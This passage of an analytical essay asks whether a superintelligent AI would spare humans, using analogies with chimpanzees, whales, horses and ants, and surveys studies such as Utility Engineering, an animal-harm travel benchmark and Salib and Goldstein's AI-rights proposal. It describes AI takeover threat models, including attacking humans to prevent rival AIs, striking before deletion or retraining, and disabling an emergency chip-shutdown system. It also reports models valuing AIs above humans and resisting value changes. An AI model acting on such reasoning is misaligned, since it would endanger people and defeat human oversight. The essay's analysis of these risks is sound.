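*Are We Their Chimps?* predicts that AI will identify with humans partly because they will build up shared memories. This could make their bond closer than the one between people and chimpanzees, who share few memories. But a commenter objected that humans don't identify strongly enough even with each other to guarantee good treatment. Neanderthals disappeared even though they and modern humans had children together.

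The commenter also suggested that today's language models, rather than humans, would be the chimpanzees in this comparison, because a superintelligence would descend from them. Humans would be more like its gods, and people don't reliably do what their gods ask. If AIs favoured their closest relatives, as people tend to, they would favour other AIs.

Another version of the idea is that AI will love humans as its parents. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?* that almost all mammals and birds care for their young, but grown offspring look after their parents in only a few species. Humans do this, probably because we have long childhoods and grandparents help raise children. An AI has no such history. It could still learn the attitude from human writing, which has many examples of devoted sons and daughters, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to learn a strange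 version, such as one that might lead it to keep people alive against their will.

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has also used this comparison, writing that its relationship to Claude "has analogies to parents raising a child" (quoted in *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*). The passage is about what the company may owe Claude, and doesn't predict that Claude will care for the company in return.

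### Maternal care

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, proposed at a conference in Las Vegas that companies give AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* that Hinton called a mother and her baby the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. An AI could in principle get rid of its maternal instinct, but Hinton expects that most wouldn't want to, because they wouldn't want us to die.

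Mothers' care for their babies is a better precedent than people's treatment of chimpanzees or whales. Mothers often make large sacrifices for their babies, whereas people mostly spared animals when doing so took little effort. Babies also don't have to be clever or useful to get care.

But evolution favoured a mother's devotion because she shares half her genes with her baby, and an AI would have no such link to us. Maternal care also has limits. Giant pandas often have twins and usually abandon one. *What can we learn from parent-child alignment for AI?* calls parental love a partial solution at best, because many human parents neglect or abuse their children. Even a perfect mother makes most of her baby's decisions. She normally stops as the child grows up, but humans might never catch up with a superintelligence. Maternal care could therefore satisfy the first three levels of sparing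 while leaving humans with little control over their lives.

Besides proposing maternal AI, Hinton has called for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. In November 2025 he said that work on maternal AI had "not really" begun.

A year later, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tried a version in a very simple simulated world where people become thirsty and ask for water. An AI can bring them water or earn a reward by doing its own task. The water is sometimes poisoned, and a person whose request is ignored for too long comes to harm. During training, a "mother" network blocks the AI's harmful choices and teaches it to judge them for itself, and is then removed.

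Balogh proved that an AI whose goal and information have nothing to do with what happens to other people will learn the same behaviour whichever outcomes count as harmful. Someone has to supply concern for those people from outside. A fixed penalty for harm works only if the AI's other rewards stay small enough. For example, an AI that loses 10 points whenever it lets someone go thirsty will give up a task worth 5 points to bring water, but not one worth 50. Balogh instead used a veto, which rules out harmful actions whenever a better one is available, however large the reward. Networks with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 trials.

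The result is relevant to the debate about slight kindness because a large enough reward can outweigh a small wish to help, but not a veto. However, the veto worked in a world with only 27 types of situation, and the AI had no way to remove it. Balogh has no general result on whether an AI would choose to keep the veto, which is the part of Hinton's proposal that matters most for a superintelligence.

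### Wealth, substitutes and reformers

Laboratories stopped using chimpanzees when they had other ways to do the research, and tuna fleets released dolphins once they could do so and still sell tuna. A superintelligence would be very rich and would have substitutes for almost anything it could get from humans. *Are We Their Chimps?* argues that people neglect chimpanzees because their attention is limited, and that a superintelligence could care about many more things at once.

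Wealth can make it easier to act on a wish to be kind, but it doesn't create that wish. People have eaten more pigs as they have grown richer. Substitutes can also hurt the weaker party. Whales benefited when vegetable oil replaced whale oil, because people had been killing them for their oil. But if an AI kept humans alive because it enjoyed their company or wanted to study them, a better companion or subject would remove its reason to do so.

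Animals also needed reformers. Roger Payne's recordings of whale songs helped the campaign against whaling, and Jane Goodall changed how many people saw chimpanzees. Most people had no strong feelings about either animal, but they could vote, donate or stop buying a product. A society of many different AIs might work the same way. A few that cared about humans could persuade others to protect us, at least those with nothing to gain from harming us.

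AIs may vary less than people, though. A company can run millions of copies of one model, and copies have much less to teach each other about morality than Goodall had to teach the public. No reformer is necessary if all the copies care about humans, but if none does, there may be nobody to start a campaign to treat humans better.

### How current models weigh humans, animals and AIs

Researchers have begun to test these ideas on existing systems. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred. The team repeated the questions with the order reversed, then gave each outcome an average value (μ) and a measure of how much that value varied (σ). The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then:

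P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) ÷ √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²))

Φ turns the gap between the two values into a probability. If the gap equals the combined variation, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more consistent the model's preferences are. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

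To compare how much AIs valued different lives, the team varied how many people each outcome affected. GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as worth about ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and other AIs' wellbeing above that of some humans. These results are evidence against the assumption that AIs will put humans first.

These results come from forced answers to odd questions, and the model could answer differently if asked outright. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) argues that researchers should establish whether a model's moral choices have any consistent order before comparing its values with ours.

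Researchers have also tested how models treat animals, whose position is roughly the one humans would have under a superintelligence. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) used 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, more than half of them about animals that people eat. The models usually recognised the prejudice but seldom called it wrong. They also gave weight to mental ability, and tended to favour an animal over a human when told that the animal was more capable. A superintelligence that ranked beings by ability would put itself far above us.

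A model's actions may differ from its stated views. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as travel agents. A customer might ask for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville without mentioning animals. The model could book a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, or one of five harmless outings such as a flamenco show.

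Across the 13 scenarios, booking at random would have avoided harming animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well, and the other nine models did worse. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 avoided harm only 19% of the time. The researchers had deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to the request, so a low score partly reflects a model's effort to give customers what they asked for, as the whalers and palm oil planters also did.

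The models chose harmless options 17 to 77 percentage points more often when their instructions said they worked for a company that cared about people, animals and places. Claude Opus 4.8 then chose them 94% of the time. So the models could recognise the harm, but most of them avoided it reliably only when an employer seemed to want that, and a superintelligence that had taken over would have no employer.

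The models were also selective, much as people are. They avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. They did better on activities whose cruelty had received more public attention (a correlation of 0.58, though across only 13 scenarios). Brazilek and colleagues suspect that the models learned which causes people talk about. These results partly support Christiano, because concern for weaker beings carried over from human writing. They also partly support Yudkowsky and Soares, because the human habit of caring about some animals and ignoring others carried over too.

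### Can these tests predict what a stronger AI would do?

Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. It may have many reasons to behave well while it is weak, and some of them could disappear once it has more options. The history of whaling supports this warning. People killed few blue whales until they had ships fast enough to catch them, and anyone who had attributed this to kindness would have failed to predict the mass killing of the 20th century.

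How models change as they get larger may be a better guide to powerful AI than the behaviour of any single model. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more consistent preferences, and that different companies' models became more alike as they grew, perhaps because they learn from much of the same text. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed. That resistance would help humans if the values were good, but it would make bad values harder to correct. More encouragingly, most of the larger models strongly disliked outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, although they were answering questions about imaginary situations, with no real power at stake.

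## What changes because humans can speak, bargain and fight back?

A whale couldn't offer its hunters anything they wanted more than its oil, take them to court or help a rival defeat them. Humans might be able to do all three when dealing with an AI, so their safety may not depend entirely on whether it cares about them. But these abilities help most while the AI still needs people or has reason to fear them. People's ability to build a rival AI could also give the existing one a reason to attack them.

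### A step that can't be repeated

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading. Unlike chimpanzees, humans have a symbolic language that can describe evolution or the motion of planets, and they improve on the inventions of earlier generations. Vinding calls each difference a step from zero to one. A superintelligence could have better physics than ours, but it couldn't repeat the step from no physics to some.

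Much of that step came from culture rather than changes in individual brains. Early humans could probably have learned modern mathematics, but nobody around them could teach it. Vinding concludes that people can understand a good deal about any future intelligence through physics, economics and game theory. He also thinks a single AI is unlikely to leap far ahead of everyone else just because it has a better "brain".

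Neither conclusion shows that humans would keep power, and Vinding warns against complacency. One of his own examples shows why. Chess players have Elo ratings, which run from about 300 for a beginner to 2,882 for the best human ever. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect machine would reach only about 3,600, so the champion is much closer to perfection than to the beginner. But the standard formula gives a player who is 700 points weaker an average score of:

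1 ÷ (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.017

The champion would understand the rules, the openings and probably the mistakes, and would still score less than 2%.

History also suggests that language and intelligence don't guarantee safety. Neanderthals made complex tools and may have spoken, yet they disappeared. Native Americans had language, diplomacy, technology that they improved over generations, and the same intelligence as the Europeans who took most of their land. Vinding is probably right that a superintelligence wouldn't baffle us as completely as we baffle chimpanzees. Understanding a threat can help people prepare for it or negotiate, but they may still be too weak to stop it.

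### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, argues that ants could do plenty of useful work for humans, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for leaks in walls and chasing pests off crops. Grace is responding to people who doubt that an AI would bargain with humans, and who sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost roughly $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that they could be hired to clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. People can kill ants but can't force them to do this work.

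People can't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want, and ants may be unable to remember a promise. If people could make even a simple offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would benefit and people wouldn't have to kill the ants. AI systems can talk to people, so an inability to communicate wouldn't prevent trade between them.

Being able to talk isn't enough, though. Bruno, the laboratory chimpanzee who signed "key" and "out", could make a request but had little to offer in return. Grace accepts that humans may eventually be less useful to an AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do things we can't.

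Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a capable AI would take a person apart once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needs no payment. He thinks people keep cows partly because they can't yet turn a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. Even if the AI left people's bodies alone, a better substitute would end the trade and any protection it had given them.

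Yudkowsky and Soares claim in *Its Favorite Things*, on their book's website, that humans "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem." That may be true for a superintelligence, but it leaves open how soon humans would stop being useful. Horses stayed useful through centuries of new technology, then lost most of their work within a few decades.

### Horses before and after the motor car

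For a long time, new technology made horses more useful. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* explains that a horse could pull about 50 times as much cargo on a canal as on a road. That made transport cheaper, so people sent more goods, and overall demand for horses held up. Railways then ruined competing coach companies. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But people and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

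Cars, trucks and tractors eventually took over nearly all the work that horses had done. The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Off farms, numbers fell even faster, from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that fewer than 3.4 million were left on farms by 1958. A 1999 survey counted 5.3 million horses and related animals on and off farms, about a fifth of the 1918 farm total.

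Affection protected some of the animals for a while. In 1940, inspected slaughterhouses killed only 6 horses and mules for every 100 that disappeared from farms. Olmstead and Rhode, quoted in *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, attribute the low number partly to people's bonds with their horses. By 1956 the figure was 49 for every 100, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food.

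Horses also took up land. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that working horses and mules ate the produce of 93 million acres of American cropland in 1915 and 5 million in 1960. Farmers used the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. Humans also need land and energy that an AI could use for something else.

Most jobs horses still have, such as racing and pony rides, require a horse. The Amish, a Christian group that avoids much modern technology, also still farm with horses. Humans might likewise keep some work if AIs specifically wanted humans to do it, but that would depend on the AIs' preferences rather than on human skill.

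### What comparative advantage does and doesn't guarantee

Economists often answer the comparison with horses by pointing to comparative advantage, an idea of the 19th-century economist David Ricardo. Even someone who is worse at every task can be useful by doing the task where they are least far behind. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses invented figures to explain how this works:

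| | Acres ploughed in a day | Ton-miles hauled in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 5 |
| Tractor | 5 | 50 |

(A ton-mile is one ton carried one mile.)

The tractor is better at both ploughing and hauling. But in the time it takes to plough an acre, the tractor could haul 10 ton-miles, while the horse could haul only 5 in the time it takes to do the same. A farmer who owns both should therefore plough an acre with the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

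If hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, a horse that hauls 10 ton-miles a day does $1 worth of work. The farmer makes money if the horse costs 80 cents a day to feed and shelter, but loses money if it costs $1.20. The horse's comparative advantage is the same in both cases. Similarly, humans would always be relatively good at something, but that work might not pay enough to live on.

*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that humans are unlikely to lose their work as horses did, because people and AIs are far from perfect substitutes and can specialise. Its author accepts that history makes this plausible but not mathematically certain.

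In a simple model from the comments on the horse essay, wages hold steady only if the technology that helps people work improves at least a third as fast as the technology that replaces them. If the technology that replaces people improved by 12% a year, the technology that helps them work would have to improve by 4%. The model's author suggests that 1 to 2% would continue the present rate.

Comparative advantage also assumes that both sides can refuse to trade. Ricardo's example was England and Portugal, and *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that either country could have made its own cloth and wine. Horses couldn't refuse to work for their owners. Ricardo showed that two parties can do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, but the stronger one might do even better by robbing the weaker one.

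Europeans traded a great deal with Native Americans, especially for furs, and a commenter in *Comparative advantage and AI* rightly rejects the claim that there was little trade. But settlers also wanted the land, and many gained more by taking it than they could have by trading with its owners. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* notes that even when both sides gain from trade, comparative advantage doesn't determine how they divide the gains.

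### Humans as a threat

Unlike gorillas, which can't build a rival to humanity, people could build a second superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares counts this among an AI's reasons to kill people, asking, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" People would also try to hide what they were doing.

People's treatment of wolves supports this worry. Wolves killed livestock, so governments in Europe and North America paid bounties for dead ones, and people exterminated them across large areas.

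Christiano replied that a powerful AI could protect itself from humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggested giving each person several superintelligent AI police officers, which would need little energy compared with the person's body.

A rough calculation supports Christiano, but only for an AI that is already very powerful. If the guards used 1,000 watts per person, ten times as much as a human body, guarding 8 billion people would take 8 trillion watts. An AI that had captured all of the Sun's light, about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, would need about 2 parts in 100 trillion of it for the guards. But an AI that had just taken over and still relied on human energy supplies would need about 40% of the 20 trillion watts that humanity now uses, counting fuel as well as electricity. It might prefer to guard only people who could build an AI, or to destroy the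 computers and chip factories they would need.

Humans under guard would survive but wouldn't run their own lives. The guards would be there to protect the AI from humans, whereas the rangers who follow mountain gorillas all day are there to protect the gorillas from people.

### Legal agreements between humans and AIs

Lawyers have tried to win legal rights for apes because apes are weaker than people, but *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes rights for AIs because they may become strong enough to be dangerous. These rights would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them.

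Under present law an AI is property, as a chimpanzee is, and its owner can delete or retrain it. An AI with goals of its own therefore has a reason to attack before that happens, which in turn gives humans a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with invented payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
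| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A contract not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because the winner of a war could ignore the courts. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Property would also give AIs something to lose, so courts could impose duties on them and fine them for breaking the rules. (American judges have refused rights to animals partly because animals can't bear duties.)

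The result depends on how long both sides expect the trading to last. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance after each trade that the arrangement would end, they could expect about 1,000 trades, worth only 3,000 in total, and attacking would be worth more. Salib and Goldstein say that if the two sides valued future gains less than present ones, they would generally need more trades to make peace the better choice. But if they discounted the future heavily enough, no number of trades would be enough.

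Clark's whaling company had a similar choice between earning a steady income and taking all the whales at once. An AI that could double its industry every month would be like a whaler facing an enormous interest rate, and it might gain more by seizing human resources and investing them than by waiting for income from trade.

Even if both sides would be better off at peace, each must trust the other to keep it. If either expects an attack, its best response is still to attack. Salib and Goldstein think that granting AIs rights would help by showing that humans intend to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade encourages peace. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. But those groups were far closer in power than humans and a superintelligence would be.

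The proposal is meant for AIs of moderate power, which could seriously harm humanity but might lose a war. People can control weaker AIs without it, and it wouldn't restrain an AI that could win easily. Salib and Goldstein expect the middle range to be wide. They imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and pays people to maintain its computers so it can spend more computing time on mathematics. This arrangement works if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to survive. If it is short of energy, it would do better to take the power supply and let people starve.

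The proposal could also help an AI become too strong to need it, because an AI that owns property could buy more computers or even weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves without oversight. But those limits would depend on human courts still being able to enforce them. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native nations and broke many of them as it grew stronger and its settlers wanted more land.

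### How bargaining power fades

Salib and Goldstein's account of war can show how much an AI would have to concede to humans. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 0.5 × 80% = 40%. Both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more than that. In general, the smallest share a purely self-interested AI would accept is:

its chance of winning × the share of resources that would survive the war

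An AI with a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 1% of resources could expect to end up with about 98% of them, so it would have no reason to leave humans more than about 2%. That might still be enough for people to live well, but their share would shrink to nothing as the AI became certain of an easy victory.

Humans could slow this by making war more destructive for the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI more than it hurt people. But the AI would then have a reason to disable the system before humans could use it.

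| Human ability | While an AI still depends on people | Once it could defeat them easily |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what is happening | Helps people prepare | Helps little |
| Useful work | A reason to keep people alive | Probably fades, unless the AI wants humans in particular |
| Building a rival AI | Gives humans leverage, but also a reason to attack them | A small threat that the AI could guard against |
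| Making contracts | Could make peace more profitable than war | Fails if the AI can ignore the courts |
| Saying what they want | Makes deals possible | Helps only if the AI cares |

Speech could stay useful longer than bargaining or fighting back, but only if the AI were at least slightly kind. Such an AI could ask us what we want, whereas people have to guess what a cow or a whale wants.
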